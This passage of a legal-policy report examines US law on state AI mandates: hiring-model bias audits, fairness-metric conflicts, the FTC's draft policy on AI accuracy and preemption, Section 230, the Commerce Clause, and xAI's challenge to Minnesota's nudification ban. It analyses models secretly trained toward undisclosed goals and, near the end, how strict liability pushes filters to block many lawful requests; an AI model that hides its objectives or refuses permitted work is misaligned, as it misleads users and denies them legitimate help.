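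GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose the white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. That is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that researchers had found among human recruiters at large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

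These averages hide some arbitrary decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, and in 443 of those it favoured the Black candidate. So an applicant could lose an interview because of his name even when the model generally favoured his group.

Other audits, which tested different models on different tasks, have found different patterns. An and colleagues used more than 360,000 randomised CVs and found that leading models gave Black men lower scores but Black women higher ones, according to a summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect the result about as much as the bias it is meant to measure. A law that required an audit without specifying the method would leave companies largely free to choose a favourable one.

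Human review may not correct an AI's bias. *Linguistic Triggers* also describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI whose recommendations favored one race. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

Tests with paired CVs compare how a model treats two candidates with the same qualifications, while the four-fifths guideline compares groups' overall selection rates. Any consistent gap between paired candidates is unequal treatment, and removing it doesn't require favouring anyone. With the models Gao and colleagues tested, a duty to remove such gaps would mostly have helped white and male applicants, the opposite of what the Justice Department feared in Colorado. But a model could treat every pair identically and still breach the guideline by selecting 50% of group A and 30% of group B, because the real applicants' records differ.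 A gap of three percentage points between paired candidates would breach the guideline only if the favoured group's selection rate was below 15%.

### When measures of fairness conflict

A developer also has to decide what to equalise. It could aim for equal selection rates, the measure used in the four-fifths guideline. It could aim for equal error rates, so that the model wrongly rejects the same share of good workers in each group and wrongly accepts the same share of bad ones. Or it could aim for calibration, meaning that a given score indicates the same chance of success in each group.

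*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group than another would succeed. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states that the two are compatible only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

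In the warehouse example, suppose 300 of the 600 people in group A would do the job well, but only 120 of the 400 in group B would. A model accepts 80% of the good workers and 20% of the others in each group, so its error rates are equal. If the number of jobs isn't limited, it selects 240 good workers and 60 others from group A, and 96 good workers and 56 others from group B. That means 80% of the people selected from group A would do the job well, but only 63% of those selected from group B would. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76, so the model also falls short of the 0.8 ratio in the four-fifths guideline.

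A perfect model would do even worse on that guideline, because it would select exactly the 300 and 120 people who would succeed, which gives the original ratio of 0.6. Moving 27 jobs would then replace 27 good workers with 27 who would struggle. But companies infer base rates from records such as supervisors' ratings, and if the supervisors were biased, the difference between the groups might be partly or wholly an error.

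*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates, and demonstrates this on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. This result is more useful to a developer that controls both the score and the decision than to one that sells a score and lets each customer choose a cut-off.

Colorado's 2024 statute did not name any of these measures. A developer that had equalised error rates could still have faced a complaint about selection rates, and one that had equalised selection rates could have faced a complaint that its scores meant different things for different groups. A legislature could give clearer notice by naming a measure, but its choice would affect the constitutional risk. Requiring a particular ratio of selection rates would give challengers the numerical target that Colorado's law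 lacked, while requiring the same answer for CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would not.

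## Can federal law or the Commerce Clause override a state's mandate?

Even if a state's mandate passed every free-speech and equal-protection test, federal law might preempt it. Congress can preempt state law by statute. An agency can do so by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to make that kind of rule. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it doesn't bind a state or a developer unless it rests on a statute that lets the president regulate the subject.

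A valid federal regulation can override conflicting state law. In the 1980s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, banned some aggressive debt-collection methods that certain states expressly allowed, and lenders sued. Zweifel-Keegan recounts that a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had written it to override state law only where the two directly conflicted.

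No comparable statute or regulation covers AI models in general. The Trump administration has therefore looked for preemption in older laws, especially the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914.

### What Executive Order 14365 tells agencies to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, about a week after Republicans in Congress dropped a block on state AI laws from the annual defence bill. It gives different jobs to different parts of the government:

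- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they burden interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs, and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them.
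- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".
- White House advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress, which is not to touch state laws on child safety or states' own purchases of AI.

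The task force can sue, but it needs a legal ground that a judge will accept, and the order doesn't supply one. The FCC has a similar problem, since its powers concern communications. TechFreedom (2025), which wants Congress to preempt intrusive state AI laws, had already predicted that courts would not let the FCC displace laws with no direct effect on communications networks.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

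### The FTC's argument

On 1 July, more than three months after the order's deadline, the FTC released a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment. The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the agency's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices.

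The FTC infers from advertising slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" that developers have promised, openly or by implication, to aim for the best answer the technology allows. It argues that users therefore expect accuracy, and that a developer misleads them if it secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a model that distorts factual answers to correct what its developer regards as "historical injustices". Hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits, don't count as deception in themselves, because nobody designed the model to produce them.

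The FTC adds that a company's reasons for deceiving people are irrelevant, so obeying a state law is no defence. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 and is preempted.

Colorado is the main example. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC names the replacement statute, SB 26-189, as well as the abandoned original. Under the replacement, a developer can be liable for its part in a customer's illegal decision. The FTC predicts that a developer might react to that risk by suppressing accuracy and hiding that it did so. But Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) points out that even the original law did not expressly require ideological bias.

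The statement is still a proposal. The commission's two members both voted to seek comments until 31 July, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the responses would help the commission write a "final policy", according to the FTC (2026). The official record lists no effective date, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

Few critics would dispute that a state law requiring deception would conflict with Section 5. They dispute whether any such law exists.

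### Did developers promise accuracy?

Bilal Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office during the first Trump administration. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agrees that Section 5 covers AI companies but thinks the agency has not supplied the proof. He argues that slogans like those the FTC quotes are usually puffery, vague boasting that no sensible customer takes literally. If the FTC thinks customers take them as specific promises, its own policy calls for evidence, such as surveys, for each company.

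The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed answers that this shows that people rely on the outputs, not what they believe about training. Someone who trusts an answer may well assume that the developer balanced accuracy against safety, tone and the law, and the FTC concedes that users often expect systems to pursue several goals. The agency based its claim that companies might secretly distort facts on a single news report about one employee's remarks.

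The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, objects that developers expressly warn users about mistakes. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and the terms for Claude, Gemini and Grok contain similar warnings. But the FTC's complaint is about what companies aim for, and the warnings would be a good answer only if it were accusing them of promising perfection. Similarly, a buyer who reads on a label that a bathroom scale may be off by a kilo doesn't learn that the maker set it to read low.

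The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a model adjusted to comply meets their expectations. This is persuasive for someone applying for a flat in Denver, but less so for a user in Ohio whose chatbot has changed because of a Colorado statute she has never heard of.

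### Can a developer obey both laws?

Sayyed's main reply on preemption is that a company can cure deception by changing what it says, because deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what its product does. For example, if a state required hiring models to ignore gaps in an applicant's career, a developer could change its model and print above every ranking, "This ranking does not take career gaps into account." The developer would comply with the mandate, and employers would know how the model worked.

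The FTC accepts that disclosure can change what users expect, but it would require the notice to be prominent and persistent. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. This makes compliance more awkward but still possible.

Two Supreme Court cases about drug labels depended on whether the company could comply with both state and federal law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients claimed that state law required generic-drug makers to give stronger warnings. Federal law required those makers to copy the brand-name label, so they could not add a warning, and the Court held that federal law preempted the claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after an injection of a brand-name drug. Her state claim survived because Wyeth, the drug's maker, could have strengthened its label without waiting for federal approval. An AI developer that is free to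 add a notice is in Wyeth's position. ICLE says it knows of no state AI law that makes complying with Section 5 impossible.

The conflict would be real if a state ordered a developer to change its model's answers and forbade it to tell users about the change. The FTC has not identified such a law.

The agency could fall back on the looser test of whether a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest it might argue that state laws may push developers into adjustments that are hard to describe fully, making hidden distortion more likely. This argument has some merit, because retraining a general chatbot might shift thousands of answers and no notice could list them all. But the developer could still state the goal it trained for. Sayyed thinks the burden of disclosing something can't be an obstacle to a statute meant to stop deception.

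Courts also presume, as a starting point, that federal law does not preempt state law in areas states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* notes that every state has its own consumer-protection law and that the FTC often works with states to enforce them. The FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced a Michigan statute affecting natural gas companies. ICLE replies that Congress had created a comprehensive federal scheme for natural gas, and that the FTC Act contains nothing similar for advertising or consumer protection.

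### Is a corrected output less accurate?

The executive order refers to states altering "truthful outputs", which assumes that the model's original outputs were accurate. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) told the FTC this premise is flawed because a model's outputs are not inherently neutral or reliable. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents people on low incomes, also denies that removing bias makes a system less accurate (*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* summarises its comments).

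Whether correcting a model makes it less accurate depends on what is wrong with it. If a model gives two identical CVs different scores because one belongs to Jamal and the other to Greg, at least one score is wrong as a measure of their qualifications, and closing the gap removes an error. The FTC's theory doesn't apply in that case. The theory is stronger if a law requires equal selection rates for groups that actually differ in the share of members who would do the job well, because even a perfect model would then have to give up some correct predictions. SB 26-189 does not set a required selection rate.

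EPIC cites a 2023 case in which the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of injuring customers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people, with a facial recognition system whose accuracy it had failed to test. The agency treated bias in that case as a kind of inaccuracy. EPIC argues that a discriminatory system may itself be an "unfair" practice under Section 5, in which case a developer that obeyed the state's mandate would also be complying with federal law.

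Many requests have no accurate answer to depart from. Sayyed gives the examples of marriage advice and drafting a persuasive essay. He would limit the theory to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to.

### How much weight would a court give the statement?

Even if the FTC adopts it, the proposed policy statement would probably do very little to override a state's mandate. A policy statement announces how an agency intends to use its powers, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes it as normally the least binding form of guidance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court also gave no weight to the drug regulator's declaration that federal law preempted suits like the plaintiff's, partly because the regulator had given states no chance to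 comment on it.

TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter sent in March, urged the FTC to take public comments, and it did. But taking comments does not turn a policy statement into a binding rule. To create one, the FTC would have to follow the procedure Congress set for trade rules, which includes advance notice, hearings and court review. TechFreedom also reminded Ferguson that, as a commissioner in 2024, he had objected when his colleagues tried to announce "de facto rules" through a nonbinding statement.

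A non-binding statement can still change what companies do. EPIC accuses the FTC of discouraging companies from following state law by threatening to investigate those that do. A developer worried about both Colorado's attorney general and the FTC would be wise to comply with the state and tell users clearly what it has done, because the FTC has offered that as a defence.

### Is the FTC writing its own rule for outputs?

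A developer can satisfy the FTC's theory by disclosure alone, so the theory doesn't strictly require changing a model. In practice, though, if a company had to display a notice beside each answer saying that its model puts ideology ahead of the user's wishes, it would probably change the model.

Sayyed sees a constitutional problem with such a notice. The government may often require a business to state plain facts about its product, but "ideology" is the FTC's contested description of the developer's choices. A notice in the company's own words would be much safer. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) go further in *Comments of TechFreedom*, arguing that the First Amendment bars the required disclosures altogether.

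Szóka and colleagues also argue that the FTC cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without judging what is objective. The *Encyclopedia Americana* once promised "scholarly impartiality", and the FTC has brought cases against encyclopedia publishers over sales practices, but never over bias. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a complaint about Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced", because he could not have assessed the slogan without assessing the news. They add that in *Moody*, the Supreme Court rejected Texas's wish to "un-bias" social media feeds. EFF (2026), writing with two other advocacy groups, similarly objects that the FTC would end up judging which outputs are accurate enough.

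The proposal is also selective. Its examples of improper goals include "equity", avoiding disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Yet an unexplained refusal to write working malware also steers a user away from her goal. The exemption is sensible, but as Sayyed says, it doesn't follow from the theory. Without the exemption, the FTC would treat many safety measures as potential deception.

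The FTC's best reply is that the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. That argument works when someone can check the advertised claim. If a developer advertises a hiring model that "looks only at the CV" but secretly adds points based on an applicant's sex, the FTC could prove the claim false without taking a political position. Doing so would be much harder if the complaint were that a chatbot's answer about policing leans left.

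This weakness also affects preemption. If the First Amendment prevents the FTC from punishing a developer for how it shapes answers, Section 5 imposes no valid duty on that conduct for the state's law to conflict with. A developer that calls its outputs protected speech to defeat a state's mandate will therefore struggle to also rely on the FTC's theory.

### What Congress might displace

Congress could settle much of this by statute, but it has not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. The broadest attempt was a ten-year moratorium in 2025, which Senator Ted Cruz championed. The version the House passed would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws written specifically for AI models or automated decisions, including Colorado's duty of care, most bans on outputs and most AI disclosure rules. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and the Senate removed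 it from a budget bill that July. An attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed in December.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft proposal that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

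The draft would displace laws "targeting the development of AI models". That description seems clearly to cover the safety-report requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it may also cover California's rule on training-data summaries. A law requiring employers to explain decisions made with AI would probably survive because it concerns how AI is used. The wording is least clear for a state law that forbids an output without mentioning training. A developer that could comply only by retraining its model would argue that the law targets development. The state would answer that it had regulated only the output, and that filtering might be enough to comply.

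Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Proposals that the present Congress has not passed will then lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects support for heavier regulation but notes that bills must survive a veto from a president who prefers to regulate lightly. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were more willing to act but might not do so quickly.

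State mandates could survive a national standard. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, as it often does in environmental law, or it can bar them from adding any requirements of their own. A bill that both parties could accept might let states go further on some subjects but not on others.

### Does Section 230 protect a model's own outputs?

Developers might hope to use a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, against a state's mandate. It says that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider", and it expressly preempts inconsistent state laws by barring liability under them. If a Facebook user defames her neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

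Section 230's protection applies only to content that someone else provided. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot invents an accusation against a real person, the user supplied a question and the developer's model wrote the accusation, so the developer seems at least partly responsible for it. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics would fall outside the statute for this reason. TechFreedom's *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025) also argues that Section 230 does not protect generative AI services, though the group is critical of state AI regulation.

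Developers have a better case when the model mostly passes on what others wrote. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a roommate-matching site that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped to develop that content and so had no immunity for it, but that it remained immune for what users wrote in an open comments box. By that reasoning, an AI search tool that quotes a restaurant review word for word might be protected, but one that blends twenty reviews into a new claim about food poisoning probably would not be.

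Some mandates don't treat the developer as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were challenging the product's design, not anyone's post. A state rule on how long a companion chatbot may keep a child talking could fall outside Section 230 for the same reason.

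Section 230 may not protect even companies that host other people's content. The social media company X invoked it when suing over Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people spread to influence a vote. The court rejected that claim. Another court might be more sympathetic to a platform facing punishment for a user's post, since that is close to what Section 230 was written to prevent. But a developer whose own model generated the deepfake would have a weaker argument than X had.

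### What remains of the Commerce Clause claim

xAI's complaint against Colorado used the dormant Commerce Clause in two ways. It claimed that the state was regulating business done entirely elsewhere, and that the law failed the *Pike* test, which weighs the burden on interstate commerce against the local benefit.

The facts of *Pike* were unusually favourable to the business. Arizona ordered a grower that packed its cantaloupes 31 miles away in California to pack them inside the state instead, which would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. Arizona mainly wanted the boxes to carry its name, so that good melons would improve the reputation of its farms. The Supreme Court unanimously found that this interest did not justify the cost.

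Developers face a more difficult precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but nearly all of what they eat is raised elsewhere, so the costs fell mostly on other states. The justices unanimously rejected the producers' proposal for a nearly automatic rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control business outside the state. Many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere, and the Court read its older cases as mainly about states that favoured their own businesses. Colorado's 2024 statute treated developers in Denver and California the same, so xAI can't easily argue that the state favoured its own.

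The producers lost their *Pike* claim even though a majority of justices agreed with them on each of its two parts. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could still weigh such a burden against a law's benefits, but only four held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted the burden but thought judges had no way to compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objection to cruelty. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought courts could make such comparisons in principle, but that the producers had not alleged a large enough burden.

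A developer can therefore still bring a *Pike* claim, and with good evidence of cost it might get further than the pork producers did. It would need to show why it can't treat Colorado separately. The producers could have kept some pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, though this would have been inconvenient. Similarly, a company that sells a hiring tool might apply different instructions to Colorado applicants or offer the state a separately fine-tuned version. If only a new round of pretraining would satisfy the law, the developer would in effect have to change its model for the whole country. Colorado could still cite a weighty benefit, since protecting residents from discrimination matters more than the melon labeling at issue in *Pike*.

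### One resident in Denver

xAI's best argument concerns what brought Colorado's law into play. California regulated only pork sold in California. Colorado's 2024 statute protected its residents wherever the companies were. Suppose an employer in Cleveland uses a model built in California to rank 300 people for a job in Ohio, and one of them lives in Denver. The software sale and the job have nothing to do with Colorado, but the decision affects a Colorado resident. If the duty of care applied, one applicant's address would have brought a developer's work under Colorado law, and the developer might never have known about her.

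*Ross* leaves some room for this objection. The Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions between people with no connection to the state, referring to *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). In that case, the Court struck down an Illinois law that let the state block takeover bids for certain companies, even when out-of-state shareholders wanted to sell to an out-of-state buyer.

Colorado would answer that its statute applied only to developers doing business in the state, so every one of them has a connection to it. xAI, for example, has customers there. States also protect their residents from harm that starts elsewhere, such as phone fraud committed from Florida against someone in Boulder. These arguments are good for a loan to someone in Denver but weaker for the job in Cleveland. A court might avoid that problem by reading the statute not to cover the job. Even if it read the statute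 to cover the job, the example would help a developer in that position more than it would help xAI get the whole law struck down.

Developers can also object to the growing number of state laws. TechFreedom contends that inconsistent state consumer-protection rules would unduly burden the development of AI services. But two laws can differ without contradicting each other. If one state requires one bias test a year and another requires two, a developer can run two. The laws would contradict each other if one state required hiring models to ignore career gaps and another required models to report them. Even then, the developer could comply by using different settings for each state, if it knew which state's law applied.

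In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked New York's ban on sending minors indecent material online, partly because website operators could not tell where their readers were and would have had to follow New York's rule everywhere. Operators now routinely estimate visitors' locations, and *Ross* has weakened the judge's broad view of when effects in other states make a law unconstitutional. The judge's reasoning still applies in part to chatbots, because an operator may know where a user is but not where the person described in a pasted CV lives.

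Congress could also remove dormant Commerce Clause objections by authorising the state's rule. If a federal law preempted state laws on developing models but expressly allowed states to regulate their use, Colorado could enforce rules about AI-assisted decisions without having to defend them under *Pike*.

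## Can a law ban outputs or require refusals?

A ban on an AI output is in practice an order to make the model refuse, because the developer doesn't know what users will ask for. A publisher barred from printing a photograph can leave it out, but an AI developer has to rely on training or filters unless it switches the feature off. Both methods are imprecise, and a filter that catches more forbidden requests usually blocks more lawful ones too.

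Minnesota's HF 1606, which bans software that "nudifies" photographs of real people, is the main test of such a law so far. It took effect on 1 August 2026, but two months later a federal appeals court put it on hold while xAI challenges it.

### Speech that a state may ban

A ban is easiest to defend when it covers only speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children, mainly because making them involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to extend that rule to images made without any real child. Altered photographs of real children fall between the two. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld the conviction of a man who had put a girl's face on a picture of adults having sex. The court applied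 strict scrutiny but upheld the conviction because of the harm to her.

Obscenity, defamation and fraud are also unprotected, as is speech integral to a crime, such as an offer to sell stolen card numbers. FIRE, which opposes most laws on political deepfakes, accepts that the First Amendment doesn't protect scammers who use deepfakes. But the First Amendment has no general exception for lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal.

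Even for unprotected speech, the government or the injured person usually has to prove something about the speaker's state of mind. Otherwise people would avoid lawful speech for fear of making an honest mistake.

| Speech | What the law must usually prove |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | The defendant knew what the images showed, at least in a criminal case |
| Defamation of a public figure | The speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it |
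| Defamation of a private person on a public matter | At least negligence |
| Fraud | The speaker knew the statement was false and meant to mislead |
| Speech integral to a crime | Whatever the crime itself requires, often intent |

These rules assume that a person chose the words or pictures. When a model produces them, the user may have asked for something innocent, and the developer may never have seen the result. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT generated a false accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, who sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had no evidence that the company was even negligent. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to make the accusation, so the judge looked at the precautions the company had taken with the system as a whole.

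### What Minnesota banned

The Minnesota Legislature's act defines nudifying as showing an "intimate part" that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person pictured. The definition covers more than nudity, because it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*.

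The act exempts software that requires a person to apply substantial technical or artistic skill, as Davis and Pampuch (2026) explain in *Act Summary*, written for the state's House of Representatives. The act has no exception for people who consent to the alteration.

Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a prohibited use, and victims can sue for damages, according to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026). Neither has to prove that the company knew about the image or was careless, so Kosseff calls the law a strict-liability law.

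Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 for the state's ban on AI nudification, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. They had heard from three women whose photographs one man had nudified, as he had with photographs of dozens of others. Jessica Guistolise testified that he was a trusted friend who had taken a family picture from her private Facebook account. Legislators were also given an estimate that an AI tool on a prominent social media site had produced three million sexualised images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The attorney general's office identifies the tool as Grok.

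Most earlier laws punished the people who made or shared such images. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the act as part of a shift towards regulating the tools and notes that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators.

### Is the ban too broad?

xAI sued on 27 July. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nude images of people who haven't consented, and its own rules forbid users to make them. Its main claim is overbreadth, a doctrine that lets a court strike down a law that would restrict a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. A company with a valid claim of this kind can sometimes rely on other people's speech as well as its own.

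One of xAI's examples is an image of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. Others include a male politician as a shirtless strongman, ordinary swimwear, and pictures adults make of themselves. xAI also objects that the act has no exception for images with artistic, medical, journalistic or political value.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers each of these examples in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argues that parody is exempt because nobody would mistake it for a real picture, and that a satirist can still use Photoshop. It also argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and that someone who chose to be photographed fully clothed is injured when software shows him in a Speedo.

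The state's answer on swimwear helps xAI, because the state concedes that its ban covers some realistic images without nudity. Its answer on parody is also incomplete. Viewers may know that two governors never wrestled but still believe that the thighs in the picture are theirs. The state does not seem fully certain what "intimate part" means, since it suggests asking the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret the term if the meaning is unclear. A narrow reading could put many of xAI's best examples outside the ban.

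But a few unconstitutional applications don't make a law invalid on its face. The state relies on *Moody*, which requires xAI to show how common such applications would be. xAI told the court that it had suspended about 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026. It offered no comparable figure for satire or consensual pictures. The state argues that a few hypothetical images can't outweigh that record, and on the present evidence this is its strongest argument.

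The state overstates how much of the material is unprotected, though. It cites *State v. Casillas* (2020) for the claim that sexual images shared without consent fall outside the First Amendment, but the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the law in that case under strict scrutiny. A court might uphold much of HF 1606 on the same reasoning, but the state would have to justify the restriction rather than just classify the material as unprotected.

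### A tool or a picture?

To avoid strict scrutiny, the state argues that HF 1606 regulates a tool's function, that xAI isn't speaking when a user edits a photograph, and that xAI can't represent those users because it bans and even sues them. If a court agreed, xAI's claim could fail before the court considered the sumo wrestler example.

The point about users has some merit. xAI's interests conflict with those of a man who makes fake nude images of his colleague, but they are closer to those of a satirist whose request xAI must now refuse.

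The claim that the ban is content-neutral is less convincing. Changing the colour of a woman's coat in a picture might take the same software and skill as removing the coat, but only the second edit is illegal, because of what the picture then shows. The state replies that it is protecting people's dignity and privacy, whatever idea a picture conveys. That is a good reason to think the law isn't viewpoint-based, but it can still be content-based.

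If strict scrutiny applied, the main dispute would be whether a less restrictive law could serve the state's purpose as well. xAI points to Minnesota's law against sharing sexual deepfakes and to the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images after a victim complains. The state says these laws work only after someone has found the image, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. It also argues that the injury begins when the software creates the image, even if only the user sees it.

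The exemption for skilled work also makes the law harder to defend, because a convincing fake that someone spends an afternoon making by hand may hurt its subject as much as one that Grok makes in seconds. The state can reasonably answer that people need automation to produce such images by the million, and xAI hasn't argued that the law covers too little.

### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on xAI's free-speech claim. District Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in his *Order* of 31 July, refused to stop the law from taking effect the next day. xAI had requested emergency relief only three days before the law was due to take effect, nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. Frank thought this delay suggested that immediate harm was unlikely.

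The Justice Department then filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The department compared Minnesota's act with federal laws against the same kind of harm, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026).

On 4 September, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. He again relied on the delay and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He thought the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex". He left them for later, and the state's motion to dismiss will raise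 them directly.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit suspended the law for the duration of the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported, citing CBS Minnesota. The judges may have thought xAI's free-speech claim was strong, or may have disagreed with Frank only about the delay. Kosseff was still describing the appeal as undecided on 4 November.

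### Why strict liability produces more refusals

By the time Frank ruled in September, xAI had changed its product. It told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added Minnesota-only restrictions to its image tool, Grok Imagine. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI's moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10%. The increase suggests extra caution, but it doesn't show how many of the additional prompts moderated were lawful.

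The penalty gives a developer a strong reason to be cautious. Suppose a developer earns five cents from an edited image and would certainly pay the full $500,000 if the image broke the law. The edit would be worth making only if the chance of a violation were below one in ten million. In practice, the state would miss most violations and might seek smaller penalties. But even if a violation cost only $50 on average, the developer would expect to lose money on any request with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being illegal. For each illegal request, a filter set at that level could block 999 lawful ones, such as requests for a surgeon's illustration or an advertisement for swimming trunks.

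Under a fault requirement, a developer that had taken reasonable precautions would not be liable for the images that got past them. It would have a reason to improve its filter but less reason to refuse every doubtful request. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Smith v. California* when it protected booksellers from punishment for obscene books whose contents they didn't know.

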